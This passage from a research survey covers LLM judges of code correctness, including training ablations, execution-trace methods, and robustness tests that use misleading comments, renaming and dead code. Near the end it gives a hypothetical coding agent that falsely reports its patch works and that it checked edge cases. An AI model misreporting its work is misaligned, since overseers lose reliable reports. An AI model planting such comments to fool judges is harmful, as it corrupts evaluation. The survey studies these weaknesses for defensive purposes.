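| 7 billion | short | 57.7 | 51.8 | 38.6 |
| 7 billion | 4,000 | 59.5 | 55.0 | 46.7 |
| 7 billion | 16,000 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 53.1 |
| 14 billion | short | 63.5 | 55.1 | 44.2 |
| 14 billion | 4,000 | 73.2 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| 14 billion | 16,000 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 |

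The smallest judge with short reasoning behaves much as if it had learned only surface features. It beats chance by nearly seven points when the wrong programs are badly wrong, but does not beat chance when they are nearly right. The largest judge with the most reasoning has clearly learned more than surface features. It scores 66.8% on the near-correct lists, the score a judge would get by working out 51% of them and guessing on the rest. On the held-out lists, its score is equivalent to working out 82% and guessing on the rest.

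A judge that traces programs but sometimes makes mistakes would also do worse on near-correct rivals, so the 21-point drop between those two sets isn't in itself evidence of shortcuts. The judge's margin above chance when obvious defects are gone is more informative.

Larger size and longer reasoning each helped more when combined with the other. On near-correct rivals, increasing size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters added 13 points for the judges with short reasoning and 26 for those with the 16,000-token limit. Switching from short reasoning to the 16,000-token limit added 10 points for the smallest judge and 23 for the largest.

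Only part of that 23-point gain comes from writing more. The short judges started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, while the others started from versions of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. With the same 4,000-token limit as the short judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge that started from a reasoning model scored 10 points higher, so those 10 points reflect the different starting model and style of reasoning. Raising the limit with the same starting model added another 12 points, which are better evidence of the effect of writing more.

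The small judges' trouble with near-correct rivals doesn't seem to come from a lack of training on them. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter judge on a mixture in which a quarter of the lists had near-correct rivals. It scored 39.1% on the near-correct test, no better than the 40.7% of the judge trained without such lists. Letting a judge answer up to eight times and take a vote also helped only modestly, and did almost nothing for the short judges. Voting removes random errors, so the short judges probably made most of their errors every time.

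Programs from stronger generators lowered the judges' scores less. The largest judge lost 4 points on these programs with the 16,000-token limit and 8 with short reasoning. This suggests that the judges had learned to spot more than the typical mistakes of the small models that wrote their training data. But the wrong programs in this set fail at least half of their tests, so many may still have an obvious defect.

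### Removing parts of the training

The full training method is reinforcement learning on the judge's own answers, both right and wrong. Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed two parts of it in turn.

In one version, the judge learned only from its right answers. In another, it learned from a fixed collection of right and wrong answers that the starting models had written in advance. This is called off-policy training because the judge doesn't learn from its own latest attempts. On-policy training takes more compute because the judge has to keep writing new attempts to learn from. For the largest judge, each step of the full method took about five times as much compute as an off-policy step.

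The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter judges. The last two columns, both for near-correct rivals, show how often the judge gave a readable verdict and how often those verdicts were right.

| Training | Held-out | Stronger generators | Near-correct | Readable | Right when readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 90.4 | 73.9 |
| Off-policy | 82.6 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 99.0 | 68.3 |
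| Right answers only | 75.6 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 96.9 | 67.3 |
| Full method, short reasoning | 63.5 | 55.1 | 44.2 | 100.0 | 44.2 |

Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that on-policy training has no noticeable effect on how the larger judges handle near-correct rivals, and that wrong answers matter little there too. The scores in the fourth column support this, but nearly one in ten of the fully trained judge's answers had no readable verdict, probably because many of them reached the length limit. Guessing in those cases would have brought its score to about 70%, two points above the off-policy judge. Counting only readable verdicts, it leads by more than five points, though this overstates its lead if the unfinished answers were to the hardest lists. On-policy training may therefore have made the judge better at assessing near-correct programs.

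Unfinished answers also complicate the finding that on-policy training matters most for small judges. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge's average score over all four test sets fell from 44.4% to 21.1%, well below chance. But the judge trained without it gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, because it often kept writing without reaching a conclusion. When it gave one, it was right about 49% of the time, compared with 45% for the fully trained judge. This doesn't show that it judges better, since it may have finished mostly on easier lists. Still, on-policy training seems to have taught the small model largely how to finish an answer, which has little to do with code.

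Learning only from right answers lowered the judges' scores by about 12 points on average at every size. For the largest judge, training on every right answer gave an average of 51.2%, while training on at most five per list gave 67.2%. Easy lists produce the most right answers, so without the cap they dominate the training. When the 14-billion-parameter judge was trained to imitate a fixed collection of right answers, its score on near-correct rivals fell to 48.5%.

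The three long-reasoning versions in the table score within three points of each other on near-correct rivals, and all score more than 20 points above the short judge. This may be because the starting model could already do much of this analysis, and any reasonable training brought it out. Venkatkrishna and colleagues compare their judges with each other and with chance, but not with the models before training, so their results don't show how much the judges learned from the execution labels and how much the starting model already knew.

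### Choosing among sixteen programs

To check that these differences matter in practice, Venkatkrishna and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, then had each judge pick one program per problem. Picking at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and running the tests to find a correct program solved 26.2%. The judges' picks solved between 16.6% and 24.8%.

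| Parameters | Short reasoning | 16,000 tokens | Share of possible gain with 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 19.9% | 41% |
| 7 billion | 18.8% | 22.8% | 68% |
| 14 billion | 18.6% | 24.8% | 87% |

The best judge achieved 87% of the gain that running the tests would have given. With the same generator, the scalar judge of Zeng and colleagues achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain, although it was tested on other benchmarks and with 64 candidates. Among the judges without long reasoning, the one with 14 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion, and it did slightly worse than the smallest judge with long reasoning. These comparisons are rough, since each figure has a margin of error of more than two points.

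The Aletheia test sets predicted which judges were better at choosing programs for LiveCodeBench more accurately than existing benchmarks did. In 37 comparisons, one judge was significantly better than the other at this task. Average top-1 accuracy on Aletheia ranked the better judge higher in 95% of these comparisons, compared with 89% for the code questions in RM-Bench and 70% for the correctness pairs in Themis-CodeRewardBench.

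### How far the results reach

All the training and test problems in Aletheia come from programming contests, where programs are short and their requirements are stated exactly. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained each judge only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training. Their margins of error, usually under one point, don't cover this. The margins are also calculated as if the 3,000 near-correct lists were independent, but the lists come from only 137 problems, about 22 per problem, so a judge that misunderstands one problem may get many lists wrong.

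The main results use one family of models, so the researchers also trained judges from Olmo3-7B, an open model from a different family. With the full method, the Olmo judge scored 86.2% on held-out problems, 74.1% with stronger generators and 67.7% on near-correct rivals. Its score on near-correct rivals was slightly higher than that of the 14-billion-parameter judge in the main experiment, and almost 15 points higher than that of the 7-billion-parameter judge. The Olmo judge with short reasoning scored 45.1% on near-correct rivals, so reasoning mattered in this family too. But size alone doesn't determine how well a judge performs, since a better starting model made up for having half the parameters.

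### Small judges and judges that answer at once

A small judge can also do well with a better starting model. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning judge from Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model than those in the main Aletheia experiment. The judge compares candidate programs in pairs and chooses the one that wins the most comparisons. They tested it on 131 LiveCodeBench problems newer than its training problems. The candidates came from a stronger model than those that wrote its training programs.

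The judge's choices solved 84.7% of these problems, compared with 76.0% for random choice and 87.0% for a perfect selector. On the hard problems, the judge matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger commercial model, at 73.8%. However, the choice mattered on only 31 of the 131 problems, because every candidate was correct on 83 and none was correct on 17. The judge chose correctly on 28 of those 31.

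Qin and colleagues also report that the untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved 79.9% of problems, averaged over five runs, and the trained judge solved 84.4%. The untrained model therefore achieved about a third of the possible gain over random choice, and training on execution labels raised that share to about three-quarters. Training also shortened the reasoning from 5,700 tokens per comparison to 1,200. So longer reasoning isn't always better, and some of an untrained model's reasoning may be unnecessary.

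The trained judge kept most of its ability when it had to answer without reasoning, with its score falling from 84.7% to 83.2%, a difference of two problems. This weakens the idea that a small judge gets its accuracy by tracing programs in writing, although a test with only 31 useful problems could easily have missed a larger effect. Reasoning may also matter more during training, by helping the model find what distinguishes good programs, than it does afterwards.

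Judges that don't reason before giving a verdict can also be good. Qin and colleagues' judge solved 58.0% of the problems, averaged over programs from four generators, while a Skywork reward model of the same size, which outputs a score at once, solved 56.9%. On the code questions in RM-Bench, the 1.5-billion-parameter Aletheia judge scored 53% with its full reasoning limit, barely above guessing, while Zhu and colleagues' scalar judge scored 73% with 1.7 billion parameters. The starting models differ, and the two teams may have scored the benchmark differently, but a 20-point gap is large enough to take seriously. The Aletheia results show that reasoning helps a particular kind of model a great deal, but not that a judge needs to reason.

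For judges of larger software changes, reasoning seems to matter more. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a coding agent's patch would pass its tests. The model writes its reasoning and a simulated test report, then predicts a pass or a fail. With 4,000 training examples, accuracy was 57.8% without the reasoning and 71.2% with it. About 55% of the patches in their test set passed, judging by the precision and recall they report for other models. If they used the same set here, the version without reasoning did little better than a model that always predicts a pass.

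Size made much less difference. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 75.4% and a 72-billion-parameter one 77.0%. But they gave the models the tests and the developer's own fix, so the models could do well by comparing the patch with a known answer. That is considerably easier than judging from the task and the code alone.

### Teaching a model to follow execution

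Execution labels don't directly teach a model what a program does when it runs, so several teams have tried to teach this directly. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) used symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs and records the conditions under which it takes each path. If a program divides by x − 12, for example, the record shows that it fails when x is 12. They ran a symbolic execution tool on ordinary C files, kept 3,208 records in which the tool had proved that a bug existed, and trained Qwen3-8B further on them for about ten minutes.

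They then tested the model on 500 C programs. For each one, the model had to say whether a given property held, such as that the program never reads outside its memory or always terminates. The property held for half of the programs.

| Qwen3-8B | Right when the property holds | Right when it is violated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 90.7% | 49.4% | 70.1% |
| Original, reasoning | 85.4% | 48.0% | 66.7% |
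| Trained on traces, no reasoning | 80.0% | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| Trained on traces, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

Training on traces without reasoning made the model more likely to report a violation, whether or not there was one, and its average accuracy fell slightly. With reasoning added, the share of violations it found was 17.9 percentage points higher than the original model's, and its average accuracy rose. Its accuracy on sound programs fell by nearly 13 points, mostly because it reached its length limit before answering. When it finished an answer, it was right on 90.8% of sound programs and 77.1% of faulty ones, compared with 91.2% and 50.8% for the original model.

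The traces seem to be responsible for the improvement. Training on the same C files without the traces lowered the detection of violations to 40.2%, and training on all 34,495 traces, most of which recorded no proven bug, lowered it to 39.9%. The model also got better at judging properties that the tool doesn't check, such as whether a program stops.

In these experiments, reasoning alone did not help the 8-billion-parameter model detect violations, but it raised the untrained 32-billion-parameter version's detection rate from 56.9% to about 78%. Larger judges also gained more from reasoning in Aletheia. Across model families, though, size was a poor predictor of detection. When Bayer and colleagues tested 14 models with reasoning switched off, Mistral models with 8 to 675 billion parameters all found between 41% and 51% of violations. GPT-OSS-20B found 84%, more than Qwen3-Coder with 480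 billion parameters.

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, rewarded a model for predicting individual steps. They ran short Python programs and turned the record of each run into questions, such as which statement comes next or what value a variable now has. The reward was

R = 2 × ( (1 − α) × output + α × steps )

where *output* is 1 if the model predicts the program's final output correctly and 0 otherwise, *steps* is the share of step questions it gets right, and α is 0.5. A model with the right output and 7 of 10 steps earns 1.7. With the right output and only 2 of 10 steps, it earns 1.2. A reasoning judge trained on execution labels would get the same reward in both cases as long as its verdict was right.

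This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on tests of execution reasoning from 60.8% to 80.8%. A version that went through the same preparation but was rewarded only for final results reached 76.3%. On one benchmark, the two versions predicted outputs almost equally well, at 83.5% and 85.6%. But the version rewarded only for final results was right on 51.4% of questions about the path a program takes, against 73.0% for the version rewarded for steps. A model can therefore often predict the right output without being able to trace how the program reaches it. Some of the gap on path questions may reflect practice, since these questions resemble the ones in training.

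Neither Tang and colleagues nor Bayer and colleagues tried their method on a model that judges code. Tang and colleagues then trained their model to write code, which raised its average over several benchmarks to 57.1%, compared with 54.9% for the version without step rewards. Bayer and colleagues didn't test other uses.

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) came closest to training a judge. They trained models on plain-language accounts of real program runs, then rewarded them for predicting what a program would print. To choose among several programs for a contest problem, a model predicts each program's output on the problem's one to four example tests and picks the program with the most predicted passes. This solved about 2 to 8 percentage points more problems than a single attempt. With the stronger model, it did nearly as well as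 choosing by running the example tests.

A model could learn to predict outputs by guessing what a program is meant to do instead of following its code. The reward stage used only correct programs, for which both approaches give the same answer. But a model that relied on the program's purpose would expect nearly every candidate to pass, so it would be useless for choosing between them. The success of Maimon and colleagues' method is therefore good evidence that their models often followed the code, even when it was wrong. Maimon and colleagues name complex arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, as the main remaining weakness.

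Their method needs test inputs and expected outputs, and they didn't train it on pass or fail verdicts. An ordinary judge has neither, so it has to think of an input on which the program fails and work out the right output from the task. Skill at following execution may not be enough for that. Bayer and colleagues used a language model to classify why their 14 models had missed 1,069 violations. The most common reason, at 44%, was that the model never considered the case that triggers the bug. In another 27%, the model identified the bug but then dismissed it, and 19% were due to faulty reasoning.

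## Changing how code looks without changing what it does

Researchers also test a judge by changing a program's appearance while keeping its behaviour fixed. This is the reverse of testing with near-correct rivals, which look like the correct program but behave differently. They rename variables, add comments or code that never runs, or compress the layout, then have the judge assess the program again. The execution label stays the same, so a judge that has learned to recognise correctness should give the same verdict.

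### One program in four versions

This is the earlier `largest` program, which wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Here it is with other variable names and less spacing:

```python
def largest(a):
    b=0
    for c in a:
        if c>b:b=c
    return b
```

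Here it has a false comment:

```python
# Reference solution from the contest website
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

And here it has an extra function that nothing calls:

```python
def is_sorted(values):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(values, values[1:]))

def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
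        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

All four versions return 0 for [-4, -2]. The function `largest` keeps its name because the tests call it by that name and would fail if it were renamed.

If a judge calls one version of a program correct and another version with the same behavior incorrect, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Researchers can therefore find errors without knowing which programs are correct. If 20% of verdicts change after an edit that preserves behavior, the judge's error rate, averaged over the two versions, is at least 10%.

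Unchanged verdicts are weaker evidence, because a judge that calls every program correct never changes its verdict, and neither does one that relies on something the edit did not change, such as the general structure of the algorithm.

Verdicts can also change for reasons other than shortcuts. A reasoning judge may give different verdicts on the same unedited program. Compressed code is harder to follow, so even a judge that traces programs may make more mistakes on it. Both problems push accuracy towards chance. An edit that consistently moves verdicts in one direction, for example towards whichever program has a flattering comment, is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

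### Which edits mislead a model before training

Before building their set of misleading programs, Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried twelve edits on models that they had not trained as judges. They prompted three reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to choose the correct program from a pair, and the two smaller ones later served as starting points for their judges. Each edit was designed to mislead, so it either made the wrong program look better or made the correct one look worse. They then counted the verdicts that changed and calculated a **bias influence ratio**:

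bias influence ratio = changes to the wrong program / all changes

A ratio of 1 means every changed verdict went from right to wrong. A ratio of 0.5 means equal numbers changed in each direction, as one would expect from random switching.

| Edit | Edited program | 7 billion | 32 billion | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the code is incorrect | correct | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
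| Claim that it is the reference solution | wrong | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Claim that the code is correct | wrong | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Comments describing an error that isn't there | correct | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Claim that an experienced developer wrote it | wrong | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claim that a junior developer wrote it | correct | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Renamed variables, functions and classes | correct | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
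| Claim that most developers prefer it | wrong | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claim that few developers prefer it | correct | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Claim that the judge wrote it | wrong | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Minification (automatic compression) | correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Needless complexity | wrong | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Claims about whether the code is right had the strongest effect in the intended direction, while renaming and minification had little. Needless complexity had a slight opposite effect, with more than half of the changed verdicts moving to the correct program. This is some evidence that these models don't generally prefer long or elaborate code.

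The ratio doesn't measure how much damage an edit does, because it leaves out how many verdicts changed. If a share s of verdicts change and the ratio is b, accuracy on pairs falls by

s × (2b − 1)

If 10% of verdicts changed in each case, the claim that the code is incorrect would lower accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and renaming would lower it by 1.2. But if renaming changed 40% of verdicts, it would lower accuracy by 4.8 points, nearly as much. Venkatkrishna and colleagues report the ratios but not how many verdicts changed, so the 32-billion-parameter model's higher ratios don't show that it is easier to mislead. It may change its verdict less often, even if those changes are usually for the worse.

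### Trained judges and false claims

The adversarial test set uses the six edits with the highest ratios. All six are comments about the code or its author, so the set contains no renaming, minification or padding. A judge that depended heavily on variable names could still do well on it. The set mainly tests whether a judge accepts claims about a program instead of checking them.

This set contains 18,000 lists, with one copy of each held-out list for each of the six edits. The table compares it with the held-out set. Guessing is still right 32.1% of the time.

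| Parameters | Reasoning | Unedited | With misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | short | 38.8% | 31.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 4,000 tokens | 42.7% | 31.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 16,000 tokens | 49.6% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | short | 57.7% | 52.2% |
| 7 billion | 4,000 tokens | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| 7 billion | 16,000 tokens | 74.8% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | short | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion | 4,000 tokens | 73.2% | 58.1% |
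| 14 billion | 16,000 tokens | 88.0% | 83.7% |

When misleading comments were added to the code, the largest judge with the most reasoning kept 92% of the margin above chance it had on unedited code. With the 4,000-token limit, a judge of the same size kept only 63%. The smallest judge scored about a point below chance at that limit, so the comments wiped out its small margin on unedited code. During training, none of these judges had seen such comments used to mislead, so the best result is good evidence that a large judge can learn to check a program for itself.

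A small amount of reasoning did not protect judges from being misled. Of the two 7-billion-parameter judges, the one with short reasoning scored eight points higher on the misleading lists than the one with a 4,000-token limit, but slightly lower on the unedited lists. The two started from different models, which may explain some of the eight-point gap. Unfinished answers don't explain it, because the 4,000-token judge gave a readable verdict 99% of the time.

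The training method also mattered much more here than it did with near-correct rivals. Among the 14-billion-parameter judges with long reasoning, the fully trained one scored 83.7% on the misleading lists, the off-policy one 71.1%, and the one that learned only from right answers 62.0%. The evidence is mixed on whether a judge learns to resist false claims by making its own mistakes and being penalised for them. These scores suggest that it does, but among the Olmo judges, the fully trained one's score dropped more when the comments were added (from 86.2% to 76.2%) than the score of the one that learned only from right answers (from 77.3% to 71.3%).

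The fully trained Olmo judge was slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter judge at telling correct code from nearly correct code, but misleading comments lowered its score by more than twice as many points. Finding subtle bugs and ignoring false claims seem to be partly separate skills.

The test set also contains a shortcut, because the correct program is the odd one out in any list of three or more. Flattering comments are added to every wrong program but not to the correct one, while disparaging comments are added only to the correct one. The judges could not have learned this shortcut in training, but a judge that reasons at length might detect it when four out of five programs are labeled as the reference solution. Adding the comments at random would remove the shortcut.

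In another experiment, Venkatkrishna and colleagues added the comments at random so that they wouldn't give away the answer. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter judges on a mixture in which a quarter of the lists had edited programs. The judge with short reasoning scored 31.6% on the misleading lists, compared with 31.0% without this training. The fully trained judge with long reasoning scored 34.1%, within the range of same-sized judges trained only on unedited code. Training with misleading comments therefore made little difference for models this small, perhaps because ignoring a comment only helps a judge that has some other way to decide.

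### What edits do to judges that were only prompted

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested renaming and padding more directly. It prompted general models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, to judge code without fine-tuning them. The results therefore show how a model may judge code before it is trained as a judge, but they don't directly measure what models learn from execution labels.

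For each of five languages, the researchers took 200 beginner contest problems and one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. The incorrect solutions ran but gave wrong answers. The researchers removed all existing comments, applied one of six edits, and had each model reason step by step before deciding whether a program was correct. For each of two models, the table shows the share of correct Python programs that the model called correct, followed by the share of incorrect ones that it called correct.

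| Edit | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 36.9% | 49.0% / 16.5% |
| The comment "correct code" | 92.2% / 49.0% | 83.3% / 41.9% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% / 17.5% | 24.5% / 7.0% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% / 44.6% | 50.0% / 18.1% |
| One unused function | 77.7% / 32.8% | 44.4% / 17.2% |

The comments strongly affected the models' verdicts. In Java, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs fell by 26.7 percentage points when comments misdescribed the task. But the comments shifted verdicts on correct and incorrect programs in the same direction. GPT-4o approved correct Python programs 48 points more often than incorrect ones before any edit, and 43 points more often after either kind of comment. With Llama, the "correct code" comment widened this gap in approval rates from 33 points to 41, because it had been rejecting half of the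 correct programs.

So these comments mostly changed how readily GPT-4o approved any program, and had much less effect on its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. If every candidate in best-of-N selection had the same comment, the ranking might hardly change. The danger is greatest when only some candidates have it. A judge that accepts or rejects a single program is also vulnerable, because its scores rise whether or not the program works.

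Following a comment can be reasonable. Programmers do write honest notes about cases their code can't handle, and a judge that ignored these notes would lose useful evidence. A comment that misdescribes the task may also lead a judge to treat the program as written for a different task. The judge is wrong, however, to give a comment more weight than code it can check.

Renaming had a smaller effect, with an average shift of 4.3 points across all models and languages, compared with 15.3 for misdescribed tasks. It made the models more likely to approve programs in 80% of cases. Moon and colleagues varied the length of the random names in tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that names of two or more letters raised approval, with longer names raising it further. This makes the low ratio for renaming in the Aletheia experiment harder to interpret. Venkatkrishna and colleagues renamed only the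 correct program, to make it look worse, but if random names tend to make code look better, renaming the wrong program would have been a stronger test.

Moon and colleagues padded each Python program with up to eight unused functions. Adding eight made the programs more than five times as long and raised Gemini's approval of incorrect programs from 36.5% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 79.7% to 89.3%. Adding one had no consistent effect. Gemini may have been responding to the extra length or to the presence of competent code, since the unused functions came from verified solutions to other problems. Padding with poor code of the same length would help to separate the two.

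Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the average shift from 8.4 points to 4.1 on incorrect programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. It also lowered accuracy on unedited code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

The text around a program can also affect how it is judged. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left the code unchanged and added cues to the prompts of judges they had not fine-tuned. A distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5% when it compared sets of unit tests. Cues generally raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one, so a study whose cues always favour the right answer, or always the wrong one, will measure only one of these effects.

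### Finding a faulty line after an edit

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on a related task in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*. They inserted a simple bug, such as an off-by-one error, into 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models to name the faulty line. These models were also only prompted. They were told in the prompt that the program was incorrect, so they never had to judge that for themselves.

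When a model found a bug in a program, the researchers edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the model to find the bug again. The models missed 78% of the bugs they had found before. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a wrong loop bound in a program that places queens on a chessboard. After the researchers changed two names and added a false comment, the model identified a different line as the bug.

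The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits. Eight of the ten models found fewer than half of the bugs of every type in the unedited programs, and some of those successes were probably lucky. Suppose a model finds a bug in 30% of attempts and chance alone decides which attempts succeed. On a second try, it would miss 70% of the bugs it had found earlier, even if nobody had edited the programs. Haroon and colleagues report no second attempt at the unedited programs, which would have shown how many misses the edits caused.

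Comparisons between edits are more informative, because luck affects all of them. On bugs they had already found, the models were right 29.0% of the time after misleading variable names, 25.6% after misleading comments and 20.4% after dead code (code that never runs or has no effect). Accuracy also fell with more edits, from 42.9% with one edit to 29.3% with eight in Python, and from 15.8% to 8.6% in Java. These differences show that the models were sensitive to text that has no bearing on the bug.

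Part of the sensitivity may be to where a bug is in the program. Of the bugs that the models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. This could explain why changing only the order of the functions in Java programs reduced accuracy by 83%. Dead code also pushes later lines further down and gives the model more lines to choose from when locating the bug. A judge might therefore miss a bug in a padded program because it processes long programs less thoroughly, even if it has no preference for length.

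### Models trained on labels

The most direct test would be to change a program's names, padding or formatting, one edit at a time, and check whether a judge trained on execution labels changes its verdict. No such test seems to have appeared as of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from models trained for related tasks.

A clone detector predicts whether two programs do the same thing. Researchers usually train it on labelled pairs. Like a judge, it can learn to rely on names and layout, because programs that do the same thing often share them. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) reports AUC before and after edits that preserve behaviour. The AUC of CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, fell from 0.968 to 0.861 on one dataset and from 0.968 to 0.466 on another, slightly worse than guessing. The AUC of Mamba, a newer design, fell from 0.994 to 0.520 on the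 second dataset. AUC doesn't depend on how strict a detector is, so these drops mean the detectors were worse at telling matching programs from others after the edits.

A method that relied on prompting had a lower AUC on the first dataset before the edits, 0.825, but scored 0.833 after them. In this case, training on labels seems to have made the model more accurate on familiar-looking code but also more reliant on the code's appearance. Models that search for code matching a description have a similar weakness. *CLARC* (2026) found that every search model it tested, including those that did best on ordinary code, got substantially worse when neutral or random names replaced the original ones.

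These results show that a model can be highly accurate on labelled data and still depend heavily on names. They may not apply to a large reasoning judge, because clone detectors like CodeBERT are far smaller, and search models have a legitimate use for names when matching words in a description to code.

Reward models are closer to the judges in question. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models, which were trained to score many kinds of answers rather than on test results. The edits to Python code included minifying both programs in a pair, adding "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one, and pasting the wrong program after the correct one's final `return`, where it could never run. Across the edits to chat, mathematics, code and safety questions, the models consistently lost accuracy and often did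 worse than chance.

The same kind of test could show whether length itself raises CodeScaler's scores or whether differences in problem difficulty explain its apparent preference for longer code. The test would add an unused function to a failed program and check whether its score rises. Difficulty can't affect the result because the problem stays the same, and chance can't affect it because a scalar reward model always gives the same text the same score.

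### Training a judge to ignore appearance

Ordinary training never shows a judge two versions of one program and requires equal scores. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues added that requirement to the loss:

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

Here s is the score that the answer y should get, ỹ is a reworded copy of the answer, and α sets the size of the penalty for a difference between the two scores. They used α = 10, conversational training data, and copies reworded by a language model.

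The resulting model also lost less accuracy on edits it had never seen. On questions about code and mathematics, the edits lowered the standard model's accuracy by 20.7 percentage points and the new model's by 15.8. Accuracy on unedited questions fell slightly, from 86.6% to 84.9%. Simply adding the reworded copies as extra training examples helped less, with a loss of 18.2 points on edited questions.

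This method should suit code better than conversation. A language model may change a sentence's meaning when rewording it, whereas a simple tool can rename a program's variables without changing what the program does, and the tests can confirm that the copy gets the same label. But training the judge to give renamed copies equal scores only removes its reliance on names. It could still favour a familiar algorithm or a long program unless the copies varied those features too, and rewriting a program's algorithm is harder than renaming its variables.

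## Judges of coding agents: the patch or the agent's account of it

Researchers testing whether false comments mislead a judge had to write the comments themselves, but coding agents make claims about their own work without prompting. An agent working on a software issue reads files, edits them, runs commands and remarks on its progress, and it often ends with a summary of what it has fixed. Most judges of coding agents read this whole record, called the trajectory, along with the patch.

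Suppose an issue reports that the earlier `largest` function returns 0 for lists of negative numbers. An agent changes `best = 0` to `best = -1`, runs the function on [-1, -3], gets the correct answer, -1, and writes that the fix works and that it has checked the edge cases. The patch is wrong, because [-4, -2] now returns -1 instead of -2. The output of the run is genuine, but the patch happens to work on that input, and the summary is false. A judge that works through the patch would reject it, while a judge that relies on the run or the summary would probably accept it. If the agent had tried [-4, -2] instead, the output would have exposed the bug, and a judge could have rejected the patch without understanding the code.

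A patch is also hard to assess without the rest of the project. According to Pan and colleagues, the developers' fixes in SWE-bench change about 33 lines on average, in projects of about 364,000 lines. The judge sees the surrounding code only in the trajectory, and only if the agent opened it. The trajectory therefore contains much of what a reviewer would need, along with the agent's assessment of its own work.

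### The SWE-Gym judge

Many later judges of agents follow Pan and colleagues' design in SWE-Gym. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as a yes/no judge that reads the issue, the agent's actions and the tool outputs in order, and the patch. They labeled each attempt by running the task's tests on the finished patch.

The training set had 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful. About a third of the successes came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest came from the Qwen agent that the judge would later assess. Both sources helped. When the judge was trained only on data from GPT-4o and Claude, the share of issues solved by the attempts it chose levelled off at about 22%. With the mixture, the share reached 27% when the judge chose among eight attempts. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model raised this to 29.8%, possibly because the judge was less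 able to memorise the examples.

Choosing among 16 attempts per issue, the judge solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 20.6% and a perfect selector would have solved 42.8%, so the judge achieved about half of the possible gain.

It could have achieved part of that without assessing any code. The agent left the project's code unchanged in 13.8% of its single attempts, and in 23.8% it got stuck and repeated the same action three times in a row. If the empty patches were spread evenly over the issues, picking at random among the other attempts would solve about 24% of the issues. A judge is right to reject an attempt in which the agent got stuck, but that doesn't show the judge can tell a working patch from a plausible broken one.

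### Removing parts of the trajectory

Jain and colleagues studied which parts of the input such a judge uses. Their agent attempted each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. It solved 34.4% of them in a single attempt and 64.4% at least once in 26. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter yes/no judge on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful, and then trained other versions with parts of the input removed.

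| What the judge read | Accuracy | Issues solved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues label the middle condition only as the trajectory minus thoughts in the published table, but a draft of the table in the paper's source file shows that they kept the patch in this condition too.

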